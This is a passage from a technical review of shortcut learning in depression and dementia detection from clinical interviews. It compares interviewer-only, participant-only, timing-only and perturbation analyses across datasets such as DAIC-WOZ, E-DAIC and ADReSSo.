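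The Longformer comparison may also have been slightly uneven. Burdisso and colleagues used a small version named for a limit of 1,024 tokens. Ellie's side of an average interview fits within that limit, but the participant's side is longer, so the participant-only model may have read only part of many interviews. This probably isn't the main reason for its low score, because Watawana and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, also tried a version named for 4,096 tokens, and their best participant-only Longformer still scored only 0.71.

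Their interviewer-only Longformer scored 0.73, down from 0.84 two years earlier. Using the interviewer's words had meant four fewer people misclassified in the earlier paper, but only one fewer in the later one. The graph network's scores were again 0.85 and 0.88. The later paper presents its results as a reproduction of the earlier ones and does not mention the Longformer's drop. Because that score changed so much on the same 35 interviews, the 0.84 should not be given much weight.

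### The DAIC-WOZ test interviews

Interviews that played no part in choosing the models give a fairer estimate. Watawana and colleagues applied the settings that had done best on the development interviews to the 47 test interviews, 14 of which are from depressed participants. An independent team, Agarwal, Dias and Dollfus, had already made the same comparison in 2022 in *Agent-based Splitting of Patient-Therapist Interviews for Depression Estimation*. Their hierarchical attention model combines words into sentences and sentences into an interview, weighting each word and sentence by learned importance. They also chose their models by development score.

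| Model | Words used | Development macro-F1 | Test macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Longformer | Interviewer | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Graph network | Participant | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Graph network | Interviewer | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Hierarchical attention | Participant | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Hierarchical attention | Interviewer | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Hierarchical attention | Both speakers | 0.76 | 0.61 |

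Models trained only on the interviewer's words outperformed those trained only on the participant's words with all three architectures on the development interviews, but with only one on the test interviews. On the test interviews, the interviewer-only Longformer found 3 of the 14 depressed participants and wrongly flagged 5 of the 33 controls, which is barely better than flagging people at random. The participant-only Longformer found 7 and also wrongly flagged 5. The interviewer-only graph network did better than the interviewer-only Longformer, finding 10 but wrongly flagging 13. It classified 30 of the 47 people correctly, while always answering "not depressed" would have been correct for 33.

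These drops probably occurred because luck and the choice of settings had raised the development scores considerably. A shortcut that stopped working is a less likely cause, since the test interviews follow the same script as the others and a cue in the script should work just as well there. The participant-only graph network, which never saw Ellie's lines, also lost as much as the interviewer-only one (0.26).

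Watawana and colleagues suggest that the Longformer's result may show that models that use context are partly protected from shortcuts based on the interviewer's questions, but the experiment can't support this. An interviewer-only model can learn only from the questions, so a low score means that what it learned from the training interviews didn't carry over to the test interviews, not that it preferred the participant's language. The reversal is also based on only four depressed participants.

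Development and test scores on this corpus also differ widely for other models. Agarwal, Dias and Dollfus (2024), in *Analysing Relevance of Discourse Structure for Improved Mental Health Estimation*, list one published system with a macro-F1 of 0.96 on the development set and 0.67 on the test set. Another fell from 0.60 to 0.35, and a third rose from 0.46 to 0.62. Overfitting to the development set would explain the falls but not the rise, so some of the difference must come from having so few people in each set.

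The accuracies that Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2022 fit 33 development and 46 test interviews, three fewer in total than the official split. The team probably left out the three sessions whose transcripts have no interviewer lines. If so, two of the 35 development interviews that Burdisso and colleagues used had no text for an interviewer-only model, unless Burdisso's team restored the missing lines. Those two interviews could affect the comparison between the two graph networks, because their results on this set differ by only one person.

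### ANDROIDS and E-DAIC

The difference between the speakers is largest on ANDROIDS, the Italian corpus. Watawana and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation, split by participant, on its 116 participants and averaged the results. The Longformer scored 0.79 from the participant's words and 0.98 from the interviewer's, while the graph network scored 0.93 and 0.97. The Longformer's scores correspond to roughly 24 misclassified participants using the participant's words and two or three using the interviewer's, a gap far too large to be chance.

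A score of 0.98 is surprising in a corpus whose interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible. It may be this high because interviewers in mental-health centres treated known patients differently. The graph network relied on questions about family, the past week and work, which suggests that some of the signal came from real questions.

Another possibility is that the "interviewer" text contains more than the interviewer's words. In both ANDROIDS and E-DAIC, speech recognition software produced this text from the gaps between the participant's utterances, and the printed excerpts contain other stray phrases besides "Thanks for watching!". In another E-DAIC interview, "Thank you." appears twice where the participant goes on talking. The ANDROIDS excerpt has a "Grazie." just after the participant has begun to describe her family. The software seems to have produced these phrases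 from silence or noise, though the researchers do not say so. It also mistranscribed real questions. One participant answers "yes I do it's very useful" to a question transcribed as "Do you feel like they're possessive?", which was presumably Ellie's usual question about whether therapy is useful.

If silences do produce such phrases, the 0.98 may partly reflect how often participants pause. This is an inference from a few printed lines, and it applies less strongly to ANDROIDS, where people marked the turns by hand, so the gaps should contain mostly real interviewer speech. A team could easily check this by training a classifier on only the number and length of the gaps and seeing how close it comes to 0.98. It could also transcribe the interviewer's side of a few dozen interviews by hand.

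On E-DAIC the results are mixed. On the 56 development interviews, the Longformer did slightly better with the participant's words (0.67 against 0.65), and the graph network did better with the interviewer's (0.74 against 0.70). On the test interviews, the interviewer-only Longformer scored 0.56 and the participant-only one 0.40. A program that always answered "not depressed" would also score about 0.40, so this comparison mainly shows that the participant-only model failed. Watawana and colleagues describe the interviewer-only graph network as equal or better on this test set too, but its F1 for the depressed class was lower than the participant-only network's (0.33 against 0.47).

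The official E-DAIC split is too small to settle differences like these. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, trained 96 model configurations and ranked them by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the test set, then again on the 56 people in it. The top configuration in cross-validation ranked twentieth on the test set, and the test-set winner ranked forty-first in cross-validation. They then resampled the 56 test participants with replacement 4,000 times and ranked the configurations on each sample. The test-set winner stayed first in only 32.3% of the samples, and its rank ranged from about 1 to 19 in 95% of them.

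They also used leave-one-subject-out evaluation, which would suit the speaker comparison well. In this design, researchers train a model on everyone except one person, test it on that person, and repeat this for each person, so the score is based on all 275 people. A model that used the participants' transcripts and some simple measures of their turns had a macro-F1 of 0.62. Testing a matching interviewer-only model in the same way would give a much firmer result than the 35 development interviews of DAIC-WOZ can, but someone would first have to produce a reliable transcript of Ellie's side.

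### Dementia recordings

Pérez-Toro and colleagues compared speakers on the 166 picture descriptions in the ADReSSo training set. They trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on features from the audio, automatic transcripts, or both. These are their best accuracies in five-fold cross-validation, in per cent.

| Speech used | Text | Sound | Text and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
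| Both speakers | 81.3 | 81.1 | 85.5 |
| Participant only | 78.3 | 74.7 | 82.5 |
| Interviewer only | 70.6 | 77.8 | 76.5 |

The paper's headline figure of 78% for the interviewer comes from audio alone. It may partly reflect recording conditions, and a model trained on transcripts could not use the same audio cues. The interviewer's text score of 70.6% is more comparable to the results of the depression studies. It is well below the participant's 78.3% but above the 57% that a model would get by always giving the same answer. The paper reports the best combination of features for each cell of its table, so the features differ between cells and the comparison is less controlled than if only the speaker changed.

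According to the paper, eight of the 166 recordings had no labelled interviewer speech, which leaves 158 for the interviewer-only test. But the paper's percentages fit 153 recordings, 87 from one group and 66 from the other. The group of 87 must be the people with Alzheimer's disease, because there were only 79 controls. If so, all 13 missing recordings came from controls. An interviewer who never spoke would then be a perfect sign of a healthy participant in this dataset, but the interviewer-only test left out exactly those cases. If a model had classified all 13 correctly on that basis, its accuracy from the interviewer's audio would have been about 80% instead of 78%.

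This fits the researchers' explanation that interviewers step in to help people who are struggling. It also shows that deleting one speaker can hide a structural cue as well as expose one. A transcript of both speakers still shows that the interviewer said nothing. A team running this test should keep the empty transcripts and have the model classify them.

Pérez-Toro and colleagues also tried to predict scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point cognitive test. Adding the interviewer's speech to the participant's barely changed the typical error, which went from 4.87 points to 4.86. The researchers suggest that an interviewer can sense that someone is impaired but not how severely. The interviewer's speech still contained some information about severity, since predictions based on it alone had a typical error of 5.65 points and a correlation of 0.53 with the true scores.

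The picture-description recordings are short, and the interviewer has little to do. In *Detecting Dementia from Long Neuropsychological Interviews*, Dawalatabad, Gong and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in 92 exams from the Framingham Heart Study, 21 of them with people who had dementia. These exams typically last more than an hour, and the examiner and subject speak for about the same amount of time. The team scored how closely a transcript resembled those of people with dementia, using n-gram language models, which estimate how likely short sequences of words are. They used manual transcripts with the true speaker boundaries and tested on each exam after training on the others.

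Training on the subject's words gave an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.865 for the examiner's words and 0.871 for the whole exam. With only 21 dementia cases, a standard formula puts the standard error of each AUC at about 0.06, which is larger than the 0.049 gap between the two speakers. As with DAIC-WOZ, the examiner's words clearly predict the diagnosis, but it is unclear whether they predict it better than the subject's words do.

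The study also shows that splitting a transcript by speaker can be difficult. In one memory test, the examiner reads out a story about Anna Thompson of South Boston and the subject repeats it. Because both say many of the same words, software that assigns speakers by vocabulary can confuse them. Dawalatabad and colleagues separated the voices by sound first and used the words only to decide which voice was the examiner's. Errors in splitting the speakers leave some of the examiner's words in the "subject-only" text, and a model trained on that text can still use them.

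### Does a model that reads both speakers use the cue?

If a model trained only on the interviewer's words predicts the label better than chance on new interviews, the questions are enough to predict the label to some degree. This doesn't show that models given both speakers' words get their results from the questions, though people often conclude that it does. Those models may be using what the patient says.

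Srikanth and Rudinger tested this inference on sentence pairs. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SNLI and got an accuracy of 0.70 with the second sentence alone and 0.91 with both. They then picked examples that a simpler model could label correctly, either from the second sentence alone or by counting words and phrases, and rewrote the first sentence by hand so that the correct label changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a first sentence that puts her in a green field. They changed the first sentence to put her in the Sahara, so that the second followed from it. A model that ignored the first sentence would give the old label and be wrong.

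They made 600 such examples, half from SNLI and half from a related dataset. The model trained on both sentences was right more than 70% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change. Its accuracy was 42% on the eighth, which turned a neutral pair into one where the second sentence follows from the first. The paper's summary of the results omits this exception. A simple word-counting model got 16% right on the SNLI half and 24.3% on the other. The RoBERTa model had mostly learned to compare the sentences, although it could have done fairly well on its training data without comparing them. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", meaning that they show a model might be ignoring the rest of the input, but not that it is.

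There may be less reason to assume that clinical models use their full input than that RoBERTa does. RoBERTa had hundreds of thousands of training pairs, and reading the first sentence of each pair raised its accuracy by 21 points, so training strongly favored using that sentence. DAIC-WOZ has only 107 training interviews, and the participant's words add little or nothing to a model's performance once it has Ellie's. Under these conditions, learning the harder task of interpreting the participant's words would improve a model's performance much less.

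When Agarwal and colleagues added the interviewer's lines to the participant's, their hierarchical attention model classified three more people correctly on the development interviews and four fewer on the test interviews. The interviewer-only model beat the participant-only model by a larger margin on the development set and trailed it by a larger margin on the test set. This is the pattern one would expect if the model that read both speakers had come to rely partly on the interviewer's questions, but the differences are tiny and could be due to chance.

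Published scores would be more informative about this if researchers also reported which people each model classifies correctly. *Auditing Failure Attribution*, a 2026 study of AI judges that look for errors in the records of other AI systems, points out that the difference between two accuracies equals gains (cases only the first model gets right) minus losses (cases only the second gets right). A two-speaker model and an interviewer-only model might each get 30 of 35 people right yet disagree about ten of them, which would suggest they use different information. If they made the same five mistakes, that would strengthen the suspicion that both rely on the questions, but it wouldn't prove it, because some patients may be hard to classify from any evidence. To settle whether a model uses a cue, researchers usually test it on new examples in which the cue is misleading (*Auditing Failure Attribution*,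 2026).

Language models that have not been trained on the interviews can still pick up clues from the interviewer's questions. Ishikawa and Duke had one read whole E-DAIC interviews, including Ellie's lines, and estimate the probability of depression. It reached an AUC of 0.825, and they passed only its probability estimate to their trained classifier. They argue that this prevents the shortcut that Burdisso and colleagues found, because no part of the system is trained on the wording or position of the questions. Their argument covers shortcuts learned in training, but not what the model can infer from the content of the questions. Any reader can infer from "do you still go to therapy now" that the participant has been in therapy, and a language model doesn't need labelled interviews to connect therapy with depression. In Lin's study, untrained language models that saw only Ellie's lines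 had a median AUC of 0.59, which suggests that such inferences account for a small part of the 0.825. Lin's models and interviews were different, so a direct check would be to give Ishikawa and Duke's model only the participant's lines and see how far its AUC falls.

### When a speaker-only model fails

A low interviewer-only score doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because a shortcut may depend on both speakers' words together. Feng and colleagues showed this with an artificial version of SNLI. They put one code word in each sentence of a pair, and only the combination gave the label. For example, the word A in the first sentence meant "follows" if the second contained B, "neither" if it contained D and "contradicts" if it contained F. The code words were useless to a model given only one of the sentences, but a model given both could label every pair correctly without understanding the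 sentences.

They then found a milder case in the real data. A BERT model was right 70.10% of the time from the second sentence alone. Adding only the last noun of the first sentence raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the second sentence was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". Children near cameras tend to be smiling in the training data, so the model correctly answered "contradicts", although a person would see no contradiction between a camera and a crying boy.

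The equivalent in an interview would be a cue in how one speaker's turns follow the other's. Suppose an interviewer moves on when a control says "no" but waits and asks again when a patient does. The questions and answers might each be much the same in both groups, and only a transcript with both speakers would show which "no" the interviewer accepted. An interviewer-only model could then score close to chance, as the Longformer did on the DAIC-WOZ test interviews, even if a model that reads the whole conversation relied on the interviewer's behaviour.

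## Experiments that keep the structure and discard the words

Researchers can look for cues that depend on both speakers' turns by keeping the structure of those turns and deleting the words. If a classifier trained on what remains still predicts the diagnosis in new interviews, the structure alone contains some information about the diagnosis.

### Building a structure-only baseline

The team replaces every word in the transcripts with the same placeholder but keeps the speaker tags, the order of the turns and the number of words in each turn. The invented interview about sleep and treatment becomes six alternating turns of 5, 7, 10, 5, 7 and 3 placeholders, starting with the interviewer. The team then trains a new classifier on these stripped transcripts. Logistic regression on a few features suits a corpus with only about 100 training interviews, and its weights show which features matter.

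| Feature | Value in the invented interview |
|---|---|
| Number of turns | 3 for each speaker |
| Words per turn | Interviewer 7.3, participant 5.0 |
| Participant's share of the talk | 15 of 37 words, or 0.41 |
| Position of the longest turn | Third of six |
| Question identity without the text | Questions A, B and C, in that order |

For the last feature, the team gives each fixed question an arbitrary code. The classifier can learn that depressed participants often get question C, but not that C is about treatment. Training the baseline with and without the codes gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of questions adds to turn-taking. The estimate is rough because a fixed question always has the same length. "Do you still go to therapy now" always has seven words, for example, so even without the codes a classifier could partly recognise Ellie's follow-ups from their word counts.

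Measuring turn length more coarsely reduces this problem. *A General Model of Conversational Dynamics* (Clarfeld, Gramling and colleagues, 2020) describes 355 conversations between palliative care clinicians and seriously ill patients as sequences of short turns (up to seven words) and long ones. Its aim was to describe how such conversations flow, not to diagnose anyone, but one of its controls would be useful here. It compares the observed patterns with randomised versions that have the same numbers of short and long turns but no link between a turn and the ones before it. A team with a structure-only classifier could likewise shuffle the turns within each interview and retrain. A lower score would mean that the order matters, while an unchanged score would mean that the classifier needs only the counts.

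*Learning to Detect Bipolar Disorder and Borderline Personality Disorder* (2020) measured turns in both words and seconds. The word counts are the relevant measure for most text classifiers, which never receive the time stamps. As with an interviewer-only model, a good score from these measurements alone doesn't prove that a classifier given the full transcript uses the same cues.

### Turn counts and interview length

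*SIGMA* (2026), a study of depression severity in E-DAIC, includes a linear model whose only input is the number of utterances the participant produced. Its agreement with the true questionnaire scores was 0.144 on the development set and 0.141 on the test set, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect. This signal is weak, but it can distort other results. Software usually fills shorter recordings with zeros to make them all the same length. If the end of each recording isn't marked, a network can infer the length of the interview from the zeros. Audio-only and video-only models reached about 0.2 in this way. When the researchers marked the ends properly, the scores fell to 0.002 and 0.016. Some published results that appear to show signs of depression in the voice or face on this corpus may therefore reflect interview length.

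In the ADReSSo dementia recordings, the number and duration of the interviewer's segments differed significantly between patients and controls. Pérez-Toro and colleagues do not report the size or direction of the differences, and they did not train a classifier on these two measures alone, so it is unclear how well the measures predict dementia. Their best interviewer-only audio model used the number and length of pauses and speech segments, together with pitch, loudness and emotion features. Part of its 78% accuracy may therefore come from turn structure rather than from the acoustic conditions that worried the researchers.

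Counts like these are hard to interpret because both speakers affect them. *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023) notes that words per turn and share of talk in psychiatric interviews are clinically relevant but also depend directly on the interviewer's style.

### Timing in the DAIC-WOZ interviews

*Depression Severity Estimation from Multiple Modalities* (Stepanov, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) describes the winning entry in the 2017 AVEC depression task, which predicted PHQ-8 totals on DAIC-WOZ from 12 features derived from the transcripts. Its test-set predictions were off by 4.11 points on average, compared with 4.88 for a model of the participants' words and 5.08 for one based on sound. Six of the features described response times and pauses. Three others recorded whether the participant had answered yes or no to questions about depression, PTSD and military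 service, with a separate value if Ellie never asked. The depression and PTSD features ranked highest, ahead of response time. A structure-only test has to leave out features that record such answers, or it will largely measure psychiatric history.

Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, tested timing without such features. They divided each interview into pairs of one turn by Ellie and the participant's reply. For both turns they measured the total duration, the time spent speaking and the silence in between. They used these to calculate 24 features: the durations and their sums, differences and ratios, the delay before the participant answered, and counts of overlaps and silences. They averaged each feature over the interview and fitted a logistic regression. The features came from earlier research on detecting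 deception, so nobody had chosen them to suit DAIC-WOZ.

The team compared this model with two others, each a small classifier on top of a large pretrained network. One used RoBERTa on the participant's words, and the other used WavLM, a speech model, on the participant's voice. Excluding interviews with known data problems left 33 development interviews (12 from depressed participants) and 45 test interviews (14 from depressed participants). These are the macro-F1 scores with 95% confidence intervals.

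| Model | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.746 (0.581–0.879) | 0.631 (0.472–0.771) |
| Participant's words | 0.690 (0.517–0.833) | 0.631 (0.474–0.769) |
| Participant's voice | 0.673 (0.498–0.818) | 0.545 (0.392–0.681) |
| Timing and words combined | 0.804 (0.643–0.935) | 0.669 (0.509–0.806) |

The timing model, which uses 24 averages, did as well as a large language model. This is striking, but the intervals are wide. We calculated the following counts from the published figures. On the development interviews, the timing and text models both found 9 of the 12 depressed participants, and the timing model scored higher because it wrongly flagged five controls instead of seven. On the test interviews, both models found 8 of the 14 depressed participants and wrongly flagged 9 of the 31 controls. Each model was therefore right about 30 of the 45 people, one fewer than if it had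 always answered "not depressed". Someone who flagged 17 of the 45 people at random would find at least 8 of the depressed participants about 7% of the time. The test interviews therefore suggest that timing predicts depression, but they are not strong evidence.

The text and timing models got the same test score but were right about different sets of people. The text model disagreed with the combined model on 18 of the 45 participants, and the timing model disagreed with it on only two. The text and timing models must therefore have disagreed with each other on at least 16 participants, and each was right about half of them. So the timing model was not simply picking up what the text model had found in the participants' words.

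Kang and colleagues warn that the classifier may have learned from the choice of questions, because the timing of Ellie's turns may partly reflect which question her operator selected. This could affect much of the model, since nine of the 24 features describe Ellie's turns and five more combine her turn with the reply. If questions about therapy are shorter than her other questions, for example, her average turn gets shorter as the number of therapy questions grows. A classifier could then learn about a participant's psychiatric history without being given any words. The researchers call for versions of the test that use only features of the replies or control for the question asked.

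### What transcripts show about the visit and the patient

In *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters*, Chen, Mau and colleagues (2026) studied how much transcripts show about the organisation of a medical visit and the patient's condition. They used 439 transcripts from three ear, nose and throat specialists and one radiation oncologist. The language model GPT-5 divided each visit into phases such as history, physical exam and plan. One of the researchers checked 212 of these phases and judged 94.8% correct.

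The model was also tested on inferring patients' answers to surveys about voice, cough and swallowing problems, which they had typically completed shortly before the visit. It found no evidence in the transcript for 63% of the 2,730 survey items. For the rest, its scores agreed moderately with the patients' (weighted kappa 0.508, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and tended to underestimate the symptoms.

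Chen and colleagues conclude that transcripts show the phases of a visit but only part of the patient's state. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the phases only had to fit the transcript, while the survey estimates had to match something outside it. When the researcher checked 120 survey items against the transcript alone, the model's answer was justified every time. The model used the words to find the phases, so the study doesn't show that it could find them in a transcript with the words removed.

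Still, the result is a reason to expect shortcuts. Every transcript has phases, whereas patients never mention many of their symptoms, so a classifier gets much more consistent information about the visit than about the illness. The oncologist also spent more of the visit on plans and explanations, while the other three clinicians spent more on the exam. A classifier trained on these visits to detect cancer could do well just by recognising the oncologist's way of running an appointment.

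### Recordings with the speech removed

Audio researchers run a similar test by deleting the speech and keeping the silence. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) extracted the silent stretches from picture descriptions in the Pitt corpus, joined them together and trained a speech network on them. The network identified Alzheimer's disease with 98.9% accuracy, which fell to 63.1% after the team removed steady background noise and evened out the volume. Always answering "Alzheimer's" would have matched the lower figure closely, since the data had one recording from each of 168 patients and 99 controls. The team did not use the lengths of the silences, so the 98.9% accuracy came from recording noise, not from differences in how patients pause.

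Hand-made transcripts don't contain background noise, but the noise can still affect timing features. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) found that the non-speech parts of ADReSSo recordings predict the diagnosis better than chance, and it notes that noise makes software less accurate at marking when speech occurs. If patients and controls were recorded in different rooms, automatic measurements of their speech rhythm could differ even if they spoke in the same way. Hand-marked turn boundaries are therefore safer for a structure-only baseline.

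Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran the silence test on five corpora, including the 275 interviews of E-DAIC. They report that classifiers often did as well on silence as on full recordings. For depression, this is less alarming than it sounds. Their measure is weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size, so a classifier can score well while ignoring the rarer class. In E-DAIC, 66 of the 275 participants, or 24%, are depressed. Always answering "not depressed" gives an F1 of 0.86 for the larger class and 0 for the smaller one:

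$$0.76 \times 0.86 + 0.24 \times 0 \approx 0.66$$

The exact figure depends on who was in the test set. The paper gives 18 scores for depression, from three kinds of audio features and six versions of the recordings. Eight are 0.66 or lower, and the highest is 0.75. The full recordings scored between 0.61 and 0.75, so the main finding for depression is that these classifiers learned little from the sound, with or without speech. The scores for the first second of a recording and for the whole recording are identical to two decimals in five of six comparisons. This would be surprising if the inputs differed, and may point to a processing error.

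Results on some other corpora are harder to dismiss. In UCLASS, a set of recordings of people who stutter, silence alone was enough to identify the recording location, with a score of up to 0.89. Neurovoz has almost equal numbers of people with and without Parkinson's disease, so a constant guess would score only about 0.35. Silence scored 0.65 to 0.71 before noise removal, and full recordings scored 0.69 to 0.75. But the researchers set a strict threshold for detecting speech, so some faint or unclear speech may have been included in the "silence".

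### Timing as symptom or artefact

Timing features are hard to interpret even when they have nothing to do with the room or the choice of questions. A classifier that uses response delays may be doing what its designers wanted, because the delays can be symptoms of the illness it is meant to detect. Slow responses and long pauses are symptoms of depression, and Kang and colleagues cite clinical research linking them to psychomotor retardation, the slowing of movement and speech that is a core feature of the illness. Dementia also lengthens the gaps between turns, according to *Developing Conversational Speech Systems for Robots to Detect Speech Biomarkers of Cognition* (2025), because it damages the memory, planning and word-finding that people need to reply on time.

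Some of the best evidence that mood itself changes timing comes from comparing the same people at different times. *Identifying Mood Episodes Using Dialogue Features from Clinical Interviews* (Aldeneh, Jaiswal et al., 2019) analysed weekly phone calls between clinicians and patients with bipolar disorder. Its statistical model gave every patient and clinician a separate baseline, so lasting differences between people could not easily explain the results. During depressive episodes, patients more often paused for over half a second, and their response times varied more, though the average hardly changed.

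The clinicians' timing also changed when a patient was depressed. Their own short pauses were 128 milliseconds longer on average, and their turns were slightly shorter. People tend to adapt to each other's speech, so these changes may be an indirect sign of the patient's slowness and might appear with other human interviewers. They may also reflect differences in the questions asked or what the clinician already knew about the patient.

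Classifiers using up to 20 timing features from both speakers distinguished depressive episodes from normal mood with an AUC of at most 0.634 on patients they had not been trained on. Features of speech rhythm gave 0.739, and both sets together gave 0.764. The researchers left out the length of the call because it was "highly predictive". The clinician rated the patient's mood during the same call, and clinicians probably ask more questions when they hear about more symptoms, so the length may partly reflect the rating process.

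The simplest way to separate symptoms from the interviewer's behaviour is to drop the interviewer's side and use only the participant's delays, pauses and turn lengths. In Kang's feature set, this would leave 10 of the 24 features. It would also discard some evidence of real symptoms, because when a participant stays silent so long that Ellie speaks again, the method treats both of Ellie's lines as one turn and counts the participant's silence as a pause within that turn.

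Response-side features can still reflect which questions were asked. Suppose each interview has 50 questions, and everyone takes 0.6 seconds to start answering an ordinary question and 1.4 seconds for a question about treatment. Depressed participants get ten questions about treatment, and the others get four. The average delay is then 0.76 seconds for depressed participants and 0.66 for the others, even though depression has not slowed anyone down.

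To correct for this, a team can subtract from each delay the average delay of other participants on the same question. In the example, every value becomes zero and the false difference disappears. If depressed participants really took 0.2 seconds longer on every question, and 30 of 100 participants were depressed, the two groups' corrected averages would still differ by about 0.19 seconds. A classifier that keeps its score after this correction is not relying on slow questions alone. If its score drops to chance, the original result probably came from the choice of questions.

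Lin (2026), in *COMPASS 2.0*, applied the same correction to the content of answers. Lin scored how closely each answer in DAIC-WOZ matched the items of two symptom questionnaires. For a typical item, the question Ellie had just asked accounted for 11% of the variation in these scores, and the participant's identity for only 4%. Response times may not follow the same pattern, but it would be unwise to assume they depend mainly on the person. Lin notes that subtracting averages does not remove every effect of the script. For instance, an answer may also depend on earlier questions.

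Lin also tested whether a score based on words depends on structure. One language model's estimates of depression correlated at 0.54 with the PHQ-8 totals in DAIC-WOZ. After Lin controlled for the number of answers, the number of words and how much the participant talked about the questionnaire's topics, the correlation was still 0.52. For a simpler method on the autonomous E-DAIC interviews, the same controls reduced the correlation from 0.39 to 0.12, so most of that method's apparent success came from length and topic. Any team with a text classifier could run this test on its predictions, using the features of its structure-only baseline as controls.

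A fixed set of questions avoids much of the need for correction. With an existing corpus, a team can calculate timing only from questions that every participant received, preferably from before the first follow-up, though this leaves fewer answers per person. With a new corpus, it can remove the interviewer. In the data behind *Optimizing Speech-Input Length for Speaker-Independent Depression Classification* (2025), an app presented questions on topics such as work and home life to thousands of people, who then filled in a depression questionnaire. There was no interviewer to slow down, help or probe. But people answered between four and six different questions per session, so a comparison of their response times would still have to account for which questions they got.

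## Experiments that edit the transcript and watch the prediction

Perturbation tests directly check whether a classifier trained on full transcripts relies on cues such as Ellie's questions or the timing of turns. Classifiers trained only on one of these cues cannot show this. In a perturbation test, a team edits one cue in a transcript and compares the trained model's predictions before and after, without changing the model. If adding one question about therapy changes the prediction for a control participant to "depressed", the model was relying on that question, at least for that participant.

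### Measuring the change

Suppose a team edits n transcripts. The flip rate is the share of them whose predicted label changes. If p(x) is the predicted probability of depression for a transcript x, and x′ is its edited version, the mean change in predicted probability is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p(x_i') - p(x_i)\right]$$

The flip rate misses any change that doesn't cross the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a predicted probability can rise from 0.05 to 0.45 without counting as a flip. The mean change includes such rises, but it can be zero if increases and decreases cancel out. It is best to report both measures, separately for depressed participants and controls.

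Almost any edit changes a few predictions, so the team also needs a matched random edit, one of the same kind and size, in a similar place, that doesn't change the suspected cue. Here are invented results for a team that adds one question to the transcripts of 40 controls.

| Question added | Predictions that flip | Mean change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| About therapy | 9 of 40 | +0.14 |
| Neutral, same length and place | 2 of 40 | +0.03 |

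The neutral question accounts for 0.03 of the rise, which leaves 0.11 for the subject of therapy. A single neutral question might be unrepresentative, so the team should try several and see how much the results vary.

A change in accuracy or F1 is a poor substitute for these measures because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Lin compares pairs of models with an identity that works equally well for one model before and after an edit:

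$$\text{flip rate} = |\text{change in share flagged}| + 2 \times \min(\text{share newly flagged},\ \text{share no longer flagged})$$

For example, in a set of 47 people, an edit might cause a model to flag five people it hadn't flagged before and stop flagging four others. The share flagged rises by only 2 percentage points, but nine predictions have changed, a flip rate of 19%.

### An edit for each cue

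| Cue | Edit | Matched random edit |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker labels | Rename, swap or delete them | Change as many uninformative words elsewhere |
| Order of turns | Move the questions about therapy, with their answers | Move another block of the same length equally far |
| Question templates | Paraphrase or mask the therapy questions | Do the same to other questions of similar length |
| Follow-up questions | Add one to a control's transcript | Add a neutral question in the same place |

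Speaker labels are the easiest cue to edit, but the results are perhaps the hardest to interpret. Renaming "Ellie" and "Participant" to "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" should not change the prediction, because the new names distinguish the speakers equally well. Swapping the two labels makes the patient appear to ask the questions, which should change the prediction if the classifier correctly relies on the patient's words. A large change after a swap shows that the model uses the labels, which is not a fault in itself.

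A transcript without speaker labels still contains information about who is speaking. In *Voices as Handles*, Xu, Zheng and Harwath (2026) removed the speaker labels from 120 conversations in six collections, kept the turn boundaries, and had the language model GPT-5.6-terra estimate how many people were talking. It was exactly right for about 34% of the conversations and within one for 72%. These estimates are far from reliable, and the researchers note that counting speakers is not the same as knowing who said what. But a clinical interview is an easier case, since it usually has two speakers and one asks most of the questions.

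Software can also recover clinical roles from the words. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, used a text classifier to label each speaker in a medical visit as the patient, the doctor or someone else, with 95% accuracy when the speakers had been separated correctly. *Iterative LLM-based improvement for French Clinical Interview Transcription and Speaker Diarization* (2026) instructs language models to replace generic labels such as "SPEAKER_00" with roles, using technical vocabulary and the pattern of questions and answers. A classifier could similarly identify the interviewer's turns when speaker labels are removed or renamed.

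Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when speaker information is wrong rather than missing. Their language model received a code derived from each speaker's voice in place of a written label. On one set of questions about meetings, it answered 83.7% correctly with the right codes and 81.8% with no speaker information. Accuracy fell to 66.8% when the researchers assigned the relevant turns to the wrong speakers, to 78.1% when they gave every turn the same speaker, and to 61.4% when they gave every turn a new speaker. Because removing the codes lowered accuracy less than falsifying them did, a team that only deletes labels could wrongly conclude that its classifier does not use them.

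*Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) has a useful series of shuffles for testing reliance on turn order, although it applies them to training data rather than to a finished model. The mildest swaps neighbouring question-answer pairs, a stronger one moves larger blocks, and the last separates questions from their answers. Moving whole pairs in a clinical transcript keeps most answers understandable, so a change in the prediction suggests that the model uses position or sequence. If predictions change only when the questions no longer match the answers, the model is probably using the questions to interpret the replies, which defenders of interviewer context consider legitimate. The graph network is a good check on the procedure because it ignores word order, so a shuffle that changes its predictions must have accidentally changed the words.

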